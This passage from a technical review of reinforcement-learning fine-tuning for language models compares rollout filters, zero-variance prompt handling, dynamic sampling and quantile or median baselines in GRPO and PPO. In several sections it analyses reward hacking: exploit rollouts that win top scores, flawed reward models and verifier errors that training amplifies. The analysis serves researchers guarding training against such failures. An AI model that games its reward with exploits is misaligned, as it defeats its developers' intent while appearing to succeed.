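| No filter, several responses per prompt | 0.886 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| Best-of-N | 0.454 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| Best-random | 0.922 | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
| Best-worst | 0.952 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 74.2, 70.8 and 15.2, so best-of-N selection achieved very little. RAFT did slightly better, with 76.9, 71.3 and 17.8. BOND, which imitates the best-of-N distribution by supervised learning over four rounds, did much better, with 80.8, 75.2 and 30.0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PPO, unlike supervised learning, needs bad responses for contrast. More specifically, a critic trained only on the best responses learns to predict a top score, so a response that is merely good has a negative advantage.

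Best-random and best-worst improve modestly on PPO without a filter. The largest gap is four or five of the 164 problems on HumanEval and about five of the 160 on LeetCode. Each method's score is the best of five checkpoints on that benchmark, which favours the method whose scores vary most.

R² is a weak test of whether extreme scores are more accurate, because it rises whenever the selected scores are more spread out. Suppose the reward model's errors are equally large at every score, scores follow a normal distribution, and R² is 0.886 without a filter. With five responses per prompt, R² would then be about 0.78 for best-of-N, 0.90 for best-random and 0.93 for best-worst, the same order as in the table. The measured value for best-of-N is much lower, at 0.454, which if anything suggests differences among the top scores are a poor guide to quality.

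R² doesn't predict the results very closely either. In a second comparison in the paper, best-random has an R² of 0.841 instead of 0.922. This is lower than the R² without a filter, but best-random still has the highest HumanEval score. Fixed score cutoffs and smooth weightings that favoured extreme scores did nearly as well as selection by rank.

The mathematics experiments also cast doubt on noise filtering as the full explanation. With a reward model, best-random selection raised accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2% on one benchmark and from 92.3% to 95.1% on another. When the reward came from comparing the final answer with the known one, accuracy still rose, from 82.1% to 83.8% and from 90.8% to 91.2%. Answer checking leaves little noise to filter out, so some of the gain must have another cause. One possible cause is that the baseline sampled only one response per prompt, which had lowered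 the HumanEval score by 2.1 points in the programming experiments.

On a larger mix of tasks with a Doubao model from ByteDance, PF-PPO improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.3 points in six of eight areas, including logic and instruction following. It did not improve accuracy on code or science problems.

### Choosing the widest spread

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for a different reason. A graphics processor can generate many rollouts in parallel with little extra time, but updating the policy on them takes a lot of memory. The paper's method, PODS, generates n rollouts per prompt and trains on the subset of m whose rewards have the largest variance. GRPO then computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from those m alone, which worked better in the paper's tests than computing them from all n.

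Checking every possible subset would take far too long, but a lemma makes it unnecessary. The subset with the largest variance always consists of the k highest and the m − k lowest rewards, for some k. To prove it, take a subset with mean μ that contains a reward x at or below μ, and suppose that it leaves out a rollout whose reward is lower by d. Swapping the two changes the variance by

$$\Delta\mathrm{Var}=\frac dm\Big(2(\mu-x)+d\big(1-\tfrac1m\big)\Big)$$

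which can't be negative. The same holds for swapping a reward above the mean for a higher one. We can repeat such swaps until the subset consists only of rewards from the two ends. The program therefore sorts the rewards once and tries the m + 1 possible values of k.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the rule keeps equal numbers of correct and wrong rollouts if there are enough of each. If only four of 64 rollouts are correct and the update uses 16, the rule keeps all four, while a random choice would keep one on average.

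Xu and colleagues tested PODS on school mathematics, harder mathematics and chemistry, with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. PODS reached 99% of GRPO's best accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as GRPO did, and often ended with higher accuracy. The 3.0 is hard to interpret because GRPO trained on 8 rollouts per prompt in that test and PODS on 16. In the two tests on eight processors, both methods generated 512 rollouts per prompt, PODS trained on 128 of them, and PODS was 1.7 times as fast. On one model and dataset, maximum-variance selection also beat random selection, evenly spaced ranks and keeping only the highest rewards.

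These rewards came from fixed rules for correctness and format, so the experiments don't test a noisy reward model, which would probably cause problems. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers, and all 64 rollouts for a hard prompt are wrong. There is a 73% chance that it accepts at least one of them, in which case the maximum-variance rule is certain to keep an accepted error. Sixteen rollouts chosen at random would include one only 28% of the time. Generating many rollouts and keeping the extremes is therefore an efficient way to find both rare successes and rare scoring errors.

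### One group, with a bad and a good top answer

The eight invented scores were 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.1, 2.2 and 6.0. Best-worst selection keeps 6.0 and 0.2. For maximum variance with four rollouts, the possible subsets have these variances:

| Kept from the top | Scores kept | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 6.0 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.9, 2.2, 6.0 | 5.02 |
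| 3 | 0.2, 2.1, 2.2, 6.0 | 4.43 |
| 4 | 1.2, 2.1, 2.2, 6.0 | 3.41 |

The second row has the largest variance, so the maximum-variance rule selects it. Both rules discard the two good answers, which have rewards of 2.1 and 2.2. If GRPO computes the advantages after selection, best-worst gives the answer with reward 6.0 an advantage of +1 and the one with reward 0.2 an advantage of −1. Maximum variance gives the answer with reward 6.0 an advantage of +1.72 and the three weak answers −0.79, −0.49 and −0.44.

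If the rollout that scored 6.0 is an exploit, this prompt now trains the policy only to write more exploits. Under either rule the exploit gets all of the upward push, whereas without selection it got 87% and the good answers got the rest.

Now suppose the 6.0 is genuine and that answer really is much better than the rest. The scores are the same, so both rules make the same choice as before, but this time the choice is good. The policy learns to write the best answer and avoid weak ones, and it loses only the small positive advantages of two mediocre answers. The rollouts that maximum variance keeps already had 79% of the total push in both directions when GRPO used the whole group, so dropping the others saves computation and loses little of the training signal. Removing the top rollout as a suspected outlier would discard the most useful example and push the policy towards the answer at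 2.2 instead.

Neither rule helps with the four equally good answers that scored from 7.0 to 7.3. Keeping the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of them produces advantages of +1 and −1 from a meaningless difference in score.

### Are extreme scores the most reliable or the least?

Zhang and colleagues support their claim with direct measurements from five benchmarks where programs or answer keys could establish what was correct. They also offer a plausible explanation, which is that people and reward models can easily judge answers that match a familiar solution or contain an obvious mistake, while answers that take an unusual route are harder to judge and tend to score in the middle. The relationship also held up during training. R² went from 0.886 at the start to 0.876 at the end for the unfiltered responses, and from 0.952 to 0.946 for best-worst selection.

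The opposing evidence comes mainly from policies heavily optimised for high scores. Carey trained agents to maximise a flawed score, and they got high scores but poor results. Fu and colleagues observed reward hacking that fits the same pattern, as did Baldo and colleagues. Even Zhang and colleagues give an example of a wrong program with a high score. It combined incompatible parts of two correct solutions, a mistake that they say even GPT-4 would have trouble spotting.

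These findings are compatible if the reliability of a top score depends on which policy produced the response. Suppose 5% of a starting policy's responses are excellent, 0.1% are exploits, and both get top scores. Then about 98% of the top-scoring responses are excellent, and a rule that keeps them works well. If later training makes exploits as common as excellent responses, half of the top-scoring responses are exploits, even though the reward model hasn't changed. A check on the starting policy can't detect this, so a developer who selects rollouts with extreme scores would have to recheck the top-ranked ones during training, using a test or judge that doesn't share the reward model's weaknesses.

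The stable R² in the programming experiments suggests that such a shift doesn't always happen. But R² is averaged over groups of responses, so it could stay high while one exploit spread. Xu and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks with checkable answers and warn that results may differ in open-ended dialogue.

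## Should a prompt be dropped when all its rollouts score alike?

Choosing among the rollouts in a group helps only if their scores differ. If all eight rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, GRPO can't learn from them, so dropping the prompt from the update loses nothing GRPO could have used. It is less clear whether a developer should generate rollouts for another prompt to replace it. Some researchers also argue for changing GRPO so that it can learn from such prompts.

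### How zero-variance groups shrink the batch

When all of a prompt's rollouts score alike, GRPO's advantage formula divides zero by zero, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. If training uses a KL penalty, the penalty on these rollouts still pulls the policy towards the reference model.

The group also takes up a place in the batch. Suppose the optimiser averages the gradient over 512 prompts, and only 128 of them have rollouts with differing scores. The average is then a quarter of what those 128 prompts would give alone. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales the gradient by its recent size, which compensates if the gradient is consistently smaller. But the estimate depends on a quarter as many prompts, so its random error is about twice as large relative to the gradient, and rescaling can't correct that.

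For a right-or-wrong reward, we can calculate how often this happens. Suppose each rollout is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All G rollouts are correct with probability pᴳ, and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The two cases can't occur together, so

$$P(\text{zero variance})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

The table shows the result for groups of eight and the average number of such prompts a program must sample to get one usable group.

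| Success rate of a single rollout | Chance of zero variance, G = 8 | Prompts sampled per usable group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 30% or 70% | 5.8% | 1.1 |
| 20% or 80% | 16.8% | 1.2 |
| 10% or 90% | 43.0% | 1.8 |
| 5% or 95% | 66.3% | 3.0 |
| 1% or 99% | 92.3% | 12.9 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99.2% | 125 |

The average success rate over a dataset can therefore be misleading. If the policy solves half of the prompts 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average is 50%, but 92% of its groups have no variance. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that 30% to 99% of the prompts in a batch had zero variance, depending on the model and the stage of training. These prompts were most common at the start for an 8-billion-parameter model on hard problems, when it nearly always failed, whereas they became more common later for a smaller model on easier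 problems, as it learned to solve them every time.

The first correct rollout sharply increases a group's influence. If k of G rollouts are correct, the positive advantages add up to √(k(G − k)). In a group of eight, that is 0 with no correct rollouts, 2.65 with one and 4 with four. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* that the total cannot exceed G/2 for any kind of reward, so an evenly split group reaches this maximum.

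### Sampling until the batch is full

*DAPO* introduced the best-known remedy, dynamic sampling. The program draws a batch of prompts, generates 16 rollouts for each and checks the answers. It discards every prompt whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong and puts the others in a buffer. It repeats this with more prompts and the same policy until the buffer is full, then computes the advantages and updates the policy.

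Dynamic sampling, the last change that *DAPO* made to GRPO, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. But the comparison doesn't hold the number of rollouts constant, so some of the gain may come from the extra sampling. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed. It attributes this to training needing fewer steps, and to generation time depending mostly on the few longest responses, so that extra prompts running in parallel add little. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, also credits dynamic sampling with more efficient learning.

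Dynamic sampling did less well in a later comparison by Le and colleagues, who ran GRPO with and without it for the same number of updates. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, dynamic sampling used 2.45 times as many rollouts and raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 31.1% to 32.9%. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it used 5.29 times as many rollouts, and average accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 49.9% without it. Many of the extra rollouts came early in training, when the model solved only about 2% of the problems and filling the first batches took about 50 times the usual number of rollouts.

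Kim and colleagues compared how many rollouts each method needed to reach a given accuracy, using four model sizes and two rollout budgets. Dynamic sampling needed more rollouts than plain GRPO in six of the eight settings and never reached the target accuracy in the other two. Their version of dynamic sampling always sampled three times as many prompts as the update used, which must have wasted rollouts whenever fewer prompts would have filled the batch.

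*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling limited accuracy after about 75 steps and added more than 25% to the time per step. But the paper describes a filter that can remove the correct responses from a group and keep the worse ones. The rule in *DAPO* keeps or drops whole groups, so the two filters may not be the same.

Dynamic sampling also changes which prompts the policy learns from. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. Suppose the policy solves half of the prompts 50% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. With groups of eight, the harder prompts make up only 25% of the filled batch. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore gives harder prompts more rollouts.

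That is expensive too. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many rollouts it takes, on average, to get at least one success and one failure on the same prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1$$

This is 3 rollouts at a success rate of 50% and 100 at a success rate of 1%. At the 1% rate, dynamic sampling with groups of eight needs 8 × 12.9, or about 104, rollouts for each usable group. The two methods need similar numbers of rollouts at this rate because both require a success, which takes about 100 attempts to find.

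### Removing prompts without replacing them

A developer can also drop the zero-variance prompts and update on the rest, which takes no additional rollouts. Their zero advantages contributed nothing, so dropping them only makes the optimiser average over fewer prompts.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 48 mathematics problems per batch and 16 rollouts for each. To compare long training runs, they fitted a curve to the pass rate R on held-out problems as the amount of computation C grew:

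$$R_C-R_0=\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the level the curve approaches as computation increases, C_mid is the amount of computation needed for half the improvement, and B sets the curve's steepness. Removing zero-variance prompts gave a higher A than leaving them in. The benefit is probably small, because when Khatri and colleagues later removed single components from their finished recipe, most of the variants approached similar levels. They estimated an error margin of 0.02 in A from three repeats of the full recipe.

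They also stopped using any prompt once the policy had solved it in at least 90% of its rollouts. This raised A as well, and it saves rollouts, but the policy may forget how to solve the dropped prompts. Kim and colleagues found that 81.2% of the prompts that a model solved every time in its second pass through the data were still solved every time in the third. The model may have failed on some of the other 18.8% by chance, because a policy with a 99% success rate fails at least once in a group of 16 rollouts about 15% of the time.

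Continuous rewards need a different filter, since they rarely tie exactly. *RLPR* (2025) replaces the verifier with a reward based on probabilities. It also drops prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation, and reports that this makes training more stable. A cutoff of 0.5 would drop the prompt whose four equally good answers scored from 7.0 to 7.3, since their standard deviation is 0.11. But it would also drop a prompt whose four answers scored just as close together because of small, real differences in quality. And it would keep the group with the exploit at 6.0, where the standard deviation is 1.69.

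### Testing each prompt with a few rollouts

Dropping a prompt because all its rollouts score alike still requires generating the full group first. Kim and colleagues try to avoid this with Pilot-Commit, which tests each prompt with a few rollouts and generates the rest only if the results are mixed.

In an experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, each step began with 16 pilot rollouts for each of 384 prompts. The program kept prompts with a success rate between 12.5% and 75% and generated 48 more rollouts for each of 128 of them, which brought the step's total to 12,288, including the pilots. GRPO generated 64 rollouts for each of 128 prompts, or 8,192 per step. The range is centred below 50% because prompts usually get easier during training, so a hard prompt is likely to become more informative and an easy one less so.

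A step took 299 seconds, 1.21 times as long as with GRPO. The table compares what the three methods needed to reach an average accuracy of 57.0%. The steps and hours are calculated from the other figures, and the hours exclude evaluation.

| Method | Rollouts per step | Seconds per step | Rollouts to reach 57.0% | Steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,192 | 248 | 4.10 million | 500 | 34 |
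| Pilot-Commit | 12,288 | 299 | 2.15 million | 175 | 15 |
| Dynamic sampling | 24,576 | 453 | 4.92 million | 200 | 25 |

Pilot-Commit reached its peak accuracy of 57.0% in less than half the time GRPO took, but it didn't produce a better model. GRPO reached the same accuracy at the end of its run, and its best scores were higher on five of the seven separate benchmarks, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. Pilot-Commit's were higher on the other two, by less than a point. With the 8-billion-parameter model, Pilot-Commit had the higher peak on six of the seven benchmarks, but it had also generated 50% more rollouts over the same number of steps.

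The savings depend on having a large rollout budget. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the pilot used half of them, and the 14-billion-parameter model needed 0.51 million rollouts to reach its target, compared with 0.52 million under GRPO. The exact limits mattered little in tests on a smaller model. Keeping easy prompts made no clear difference to final accuracy, and keeping hopeless ones lowered it slightly.

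*Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts that recently gave informative groups and uses them again with fresh rollouts. This greatly reduced the number of zero-variance prompts. Here too, accuracy rose faster at first, but the baseline eventually caught up.

### Learning from identical scores

All of these methods treat a zero-variance group as useless. Le and colleagues disagree. If eight answers are all wrong, the policy has still learned that those eight answers are wrong, and GRPO ignores this only because it measures each rollout against the others. Their method, RL-ZVP, leaves groups with mixed results unchanged and gives token t in a zero-variance group the advantage

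$$A_t=\begin{cases}\alpha H_t, & \text{if all rollouts are correct}\\[4pt] -\alpha\big(\max_k H_k-H_t\big), & \text{if all rollouts are wrong}\end{cases}$$

where H_t is the policy's entropy at that token, the maximum is over the tokens of the same response, and α is usually 0.1. Suppose a response has three tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. If all the rollouts are correct, their advantages are +0.01, +0.05 and +0.20. If all are wrong, they are −0.19, −0.15 and 0. The idea is that high entropy marks the points where the reasoning could branch. The method reinforces those choices most when the answers are correct and penalises them least when the answers are wrong, so that the policy can try those branches again.

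With the same number of rollouts, RL-ZVP reached an average accuracy of 33.9% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 31.1% for GRPO, and 55.1% on the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 49.9%. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 8.6 points, on a set of olympiad problems.

The details of the method seem to matter more than the principle of keeping these prompts. On the smaller model, GRPO averaged 46.8% across three benchmarks and RL-ZVP averaged 49.9%. Replacing RL-ZVP's entropy formula with a plain +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones gave 46.9%, almost no improvement over GRPO. With the entropy formula, setting α to 0.05 gave 46.8%, and setting it to 0.3 gave 45.8%. About 70% of the gain at the best setting came from AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems.

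A short calculation suggests why plain penalties achieve so little. Let ∇p be the gradient of the prompt's success rate, and ignore clipping, the division by the standard deviation and the differences in response length. Averaged over many groups, GRPO's update for the prompt is (1 − 1/G)∇p. This average already includes the zero-variance groups, so giving them no weight doesn't bias the direction of the update. Giving every rollout in an all-wrong group an advantage of −1 adds

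$$-\frac1G\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{all wrong}}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\nabla\log\pi(y_i)\Big]=-\frac1G\nabla(1-p)^G=(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p$$

The additional push is in the right direction on average, but it is very noisy. With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, it roughly doubles the expected update and multiplies its variance by about 100, if all rollouts have gradients of similar size. It mostly pushes down wrong answers in directions that cancel over time. This calculation doesn't cover RL-ZVP's entropy weights, which could make a difference because they vary across the tokens of a response.

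A later test found much smaller gains. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to GRPO on Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, and average scores on text, image and video tasks rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The test used different models and a training pipeline that also reused stored prompts, so it doesn't refute the original experiments, but it makes a general benefit less likely. LENS, which penalises wrong answers more when the policy was confident in them, also scored close to GRPO.

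For prompts that the policy always fails, the other options add something its ordinary rollouts lack. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions to the hardest questions. RSTG trains the policy to imitate the stronger model when a whole group is wrong, and *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* puts the stronger model's help into the prompt. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the prompt's history to adjust the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. It needs no stronger model and reports better average accuracy on mathematics. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantages on hard prompts but still needs at least one success in the group.

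### When the scorer creates the variance

Variance in a prompt's scores can come from the scorer's errors as well as from the policy's answers, and a variance filter doesn't separate the two. If a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers at random, about 15% of groups of eight rollouts will contain an accepted error even on a prompt that the policy can't solve. If the policy can't solve 90% of the prompts and solves each of the other 10% half of the time, more than half of the groups with any variance have it only because of the verifier's mistakes.

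Removing the zero-variance groups doesn't change this proportion, because they had no influence. Replacing them can do more harm. Once the policy always solves some prompts and always fails the rest, the only variance left comes from scoring errors. Plain GRPO then learns from only the few groups that contain such errors, while dynamic sampling keeps drawing prompts until those groups fill the batch.

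Pilot-Commit's lower limit gives some protection. With 16 pilot rollouts, a prompt needs at least two successes to pass. At the 2% error rate, a prompt that the policy cannot solve would pass about 4% of the time, compared with 28% if one success were enough. But the limit also excludes some prompts that the policy can solve. A prompt that it solves 5% of the time would pass 19% of the time instead of 56%.

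With continuous scores, random scoring errors add to the observed variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{observed}}=\operatorname{Var}_{\text{true}}+\sigma^2$$

Suppose the true quality of the answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.54. The answers to a second prompt are all equally good, but the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. Dropping prompts whose scores have a standard deviation below 0.6 would typically remove the first prompt, which is informative, and keep the second, where the scores differ only because the judge is inconsistent.

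Dropping these prompts can help when a grading error is persistent, as with a wrong reference answer. If the policy never produces that answer, every rollout fails and the filter removes the problem. RL-ZVP, which trains on such prompts, would penalise every rollout, including the correct ones. If the policy sometimes produces the wrong answer, the scores differ, so the filter keeps the problem and the policy learns the mistake.

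Neither Kim and colleagues nor Le and colleagues measured how much of the variance came from the scorer, since both used right-or-wrong rewards from answer checkers. Kim and colleagues call extending their method to continuous or noisy rewards its most immediate open problem. A developer who uses a judge could score the same rollouts twice and estimate the random part of the variance as half the average squared difference between each rollout's two scores, then subtract that from the observed variance. This wouldn't detect a reward model's persistent errors, because the model would give the same score both times.

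## Where should a percentile threshold be set?

A percentile can select rollouts for the update, as in PF-PPO, or serve as the baseline. The baseline determines the sign of every advantage, so moving it changes which answers the policy learns to write or avoid. Tests on mathematics problems favour a baseline slightly below the group's median, but there is little evidence for any exact position.

### A quantile in place of the mean

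Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, replace GRPO's group mean with the group's K-quantile, the lowest score x such that at least a share K of the rollouts score x or less. They still divide by the standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-b_K}{\operatorname{std}(r)+\varepsilon},\qquad b_K=\min\Big\{x:\tfrac1G\,\#\{j:r_j\le x\}\ge K\Big\}$$

With a right-or-wrong reward, this baseline can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 if the share of correct rollouts is at most 1 − K, and 1 if the share is higher. At the default K of 0.4, the switch comes at 60% correct. In a group of eight, the advantages are:

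| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | Quantile, correct | Quantile, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +3.02 | 0 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +2.00 | 0 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | −2.07 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0 | −3.02 |

The policy learns only from its rare successes on hard prompts and only from its remaining failures on easy ones. The switch between four and five correct answers is abrupt, so a single verifier error there removes the whole push towards correct answers and starts penalising wrong ones. The same error changes GRPO's advantages by less than 0.3. With eight rollouts, every K above 0.375 and up to 0.5 puts the switch in the same place, so fine-tuning K within that range has no effect.

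### Does the quantile control entropy?

Wu and colleagues designed the method to address what they call entropy explosion. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the recipe from *DAPO*, which raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 (Clip-Higher) to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy surged between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it stayed high and unstable, and accuracy stopped improving. Rollouts with negative advantages accounted for most of the rise. A quantile baseline removes these negative advantages on hard prompts.

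The paper also offers a proof of what it calls two-sided entropy safety. The proof treats a whole response y as a single action and considers one small update of a softmax policy with step size η. It approximates the change in entropy as

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\ \pi(y)\,(r(y)-b)\big)$$

By this formula, the change in entropy increases with the baseline b. Between 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 therefore gives the smallest change, which should guard hard prompts against entropy explosion, and a baseline of 1 gives the largest, which should guard easy prompts against collapse. This result only ranks baselines over a single step and doesn't limit how far entropy can rise or fall.

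The formula also seems to leave out a term. In the exact gradient, the logit of response y changes in proportion to its advantage minus the policy's average advantage. If p is the probability of a correct response, that is

$$\Delta z_y=\eta\,\pi(y)\big[(r(y)-b)-(p-b)\big]=\eta\,\pi(y)\,(r(y)-p)$$

so b cancels. Averaged over many groups, and before any clipping, the quantile baseline pushes the policy in the same direction as GRPO, usually with similar force. It is also noisier for prompts of medium difficulty. At a success rate of 50%, a baseline of 0 roughly doubles the variance of the update compared with a baseline of 0.5.

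If the method helps, the reason is probably something the proof omits. Clipping is a good candidate, because it treats positive and negative advantages differently when the optimiser reuses a batch for several updates. An ablation also suggests that clipping matters. Dropping only the wrong rollouts on hard prompts worked nearly as well as the full method when the upper clipping limit was 1.28, but dropping the correct rollouts on easy prompts mattered more when the limit was 1.2.

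The benchmark results are mostly positive. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent before and after the change of baseline. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov are two other ways to prevent entropy collapse, and GSPO is similar to GRPO but clips whole responses instead of tokens.

| Recipe and model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher, 8 billion parameters | 39.7 → 48.2 | 32.7 → 34.9 | 92.1 → 93.0 |
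| Clip-Cov, 8 billion | 42.4 → 46.0 | 33.0 → 37.4 | 87.4 → 90.2 |
| KL-Cov, 8 billion | 44.9 → 44.7 | 33.3 → 33.4 | 86.0 → 88.0 |
| GSPO, 30 billion | 43.8 → 47.5 | 31.2 → 32.5 | 90.0 → 89.4 |

Ten of the twelve results improved. The largest gain, 8.5 points, amounts to between two and three of the 30 AIME problems, and Wu and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts did not fall in eleven of the twelve cases, so single-attempt results improved without reducing variety.

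About 80% of rollouts had an advantage of zero. This suggests that most prompts were either hard or easy for the policy, because when four of a prompt's eight rollouts are correct, only half of them get zero. Skipping the zero-advantage rollouts could reduce the compute needed for the update, but the policy still has to generate them.

Wu and colleagues also compared values of K on the 8-billion-parameter model. With K at 0.8, where the penalties begin once more than 20% of a group is correct, entropy rose, responses grew longer and accuracy levelled off early. With K at 0.2, training was stable but entropy was low and accuracy improved little. They recommend setting K to 0.4 if entropy is too high in an ordinary run and to 0.6 if it is too low.

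### Medians and outliers

Another benefit of a quantile baseline is that, with continuous scores, a single extreme score barely moves it. Among the eight invented scores, raising the exploit's score from 6.0 to 60 lifts the mean above 2.2, the score of the best real answer, so GRPO penalises that answer. The median stays at 1.15, so the answer keeps a positive advantage with a median baseline.

The exploit also inflates the standard deviation, so the best real answer's advantage falls from +0.62 to only +0.05. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves more generally that if the scale is a root-mean-square, the differences between the other rollouts' advantages shrink towards zero as one reward grows, even with a robust centre.

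A robust scale avoids this. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median, is 0.6 here. Dividing by it gives the best real answer an advantage of +1.75 whether the exploit scores 6.0 or 60. But it removes GRPO's limit of 2.65 on any advantage in a group of eight, so the exploit gets +8.1 in the first case and +98 in the second. Anyone who uses the MAD with an unbounded reward should therefore cap the advantage. *AGPO* (2026) tested the MAD and the interquartile range with groups of eight and found them slightly more stable than the standard deviation when rewards were binary or heavy-tailed, and about the same otherwise.

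Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, combines a median baseline with the MAD for developers who can afford only a few rollouts per prompt. The method generates one extra rollout to make the group odd, so the median is always one of the scores, and leaves that rollout out of the update. A control run also generated an extra rollout but kept the mean, and dropped the rollout with the smallest advantage. Qwen3-1.7B reached these accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

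| Rollouts in the update | Mean | Mean, one extra rollout | Median, one extra rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.9% | 79.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 84.5% | 83.3% | 84.6% |

So the extra rollout alone doesn't explain the gain. (The paper describes the two-rollout run in one place as generating three rollouts and in another as generating four.) With eight rollouts, the gain nearly disappears on GSM8K.

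Kim attributes the improvement to fewer sign flips, which occur when a badly estimated baseline gives a good answer a negative advantage or a bad one a positive advantage. In a separate test, flipping 5% of the signs at random reduced accuracy by about 4%. However, with a right-or-wrong reward, the mean lies between the two values, so it can't reverse a sign in a group that contains both. Reversals need a third value, such as the 1.5 points that Kim's GSM8K reward gives for a correct number in the wrong format, against 2 for an exact match. On MATH-500, correctness was worth 2 points or 0, with a possible bonus for format, and the gains were just as large. Fewer sign flips may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

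The MAD creates another problem for such rewards. In a group with an odd number of rollouts and only two possible rewards, more than half of the rollouts share one value. That value is the median, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by the small constant ε. The minority rollouts then get enormous advantages unless something else limits them. Kim doesn't discuss this, but the gains don't seem to depend on dividing by the MAD. In a variant without division, the median baseline raised two-rollout accuracy on GSM8K from 79.2% to 85.4%.

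With two-valued rewards, that variant is a quantile baseline with K = 0.5. If one of three rollouts is correct, it gets a positive advantage and the two wrong ones get zero. Only the correct rollout then contributes to the update, although the method is designed to use two.

### Which scores should the percentile rank?

If the aim is to compare answers to the same prompt, it is natural to compute the percentile within each prompt's group of rollouts. A percentile over the whole batch compares answers across prompts, so a filter meant to select rollouts can end up selecting prompts. If one prompt's rollouts score between 7 and 10 and another's between 1 and 4, the top half of the two groups together contains nothing from the second prompt. Scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, so the second prompt's answers may be no worse than the first's.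 Subtracting each group's mean or median before ranking would help. Wu and colleagues suggest batch-wide quantile baselines for PPO, but leave them to future work.

A running history provides more data by adding scores from earlier versions of the policy, but the cutoff lags behind the current policy. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, and the policy's average has risen by one standard deviation since the history was collected. A cutoff at the 80th percentile of the old scores then keeps 56% of the new rollouts instead of 20%. If the average has fallen by the same amount, the cutoff keeps only 3%.

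That last case shows what a percentile of the current scores can't do. A rule that keeps the top quarter of eight rollouts always keeps two, even if all eight are worthless, and it discards six even if all eight are excellent. The policy learns to write the least bad answer as eagerly as it would learn to write a good one. A fixed threshold, such as 5 on a 10-point scale, can keep none of the bad answers and all of the good ones. (A quantile baseline for right-or-wrong rewards escapes the problem through ties: if every answer is wrong, the baseline is 0 and so is every advantage.)

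A fixed threshold that suits the start of training may exclude nearly all responses to hard prompts, and almost none once the policy has improved. Fixed thresholds also require a score to mean the same thing for every prompt. A developer could combine percentile and fixed thresholds by keeping only responses that are in the top quarter of their group and exceed a minimum score.

### How much can eight samples tell?

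A rank within the group is exact. The second-best of eight rollouts is the second-best, and no estimation is involved. The difficulty starts when the percentile is supposed to represent a level of quality, such as "better than 80% of what this policy writes for this prompt". The standard error of an estimated quantile is approximately

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat x_q)\approx\frac{1}{f(x_q)}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

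where q is the quantile as a fraction, n is the number of samples and f(x_q) is the density of scores at the true quantile. Sparse scores make the density small and the error large, so high percentiles are harder to estimate than the median.

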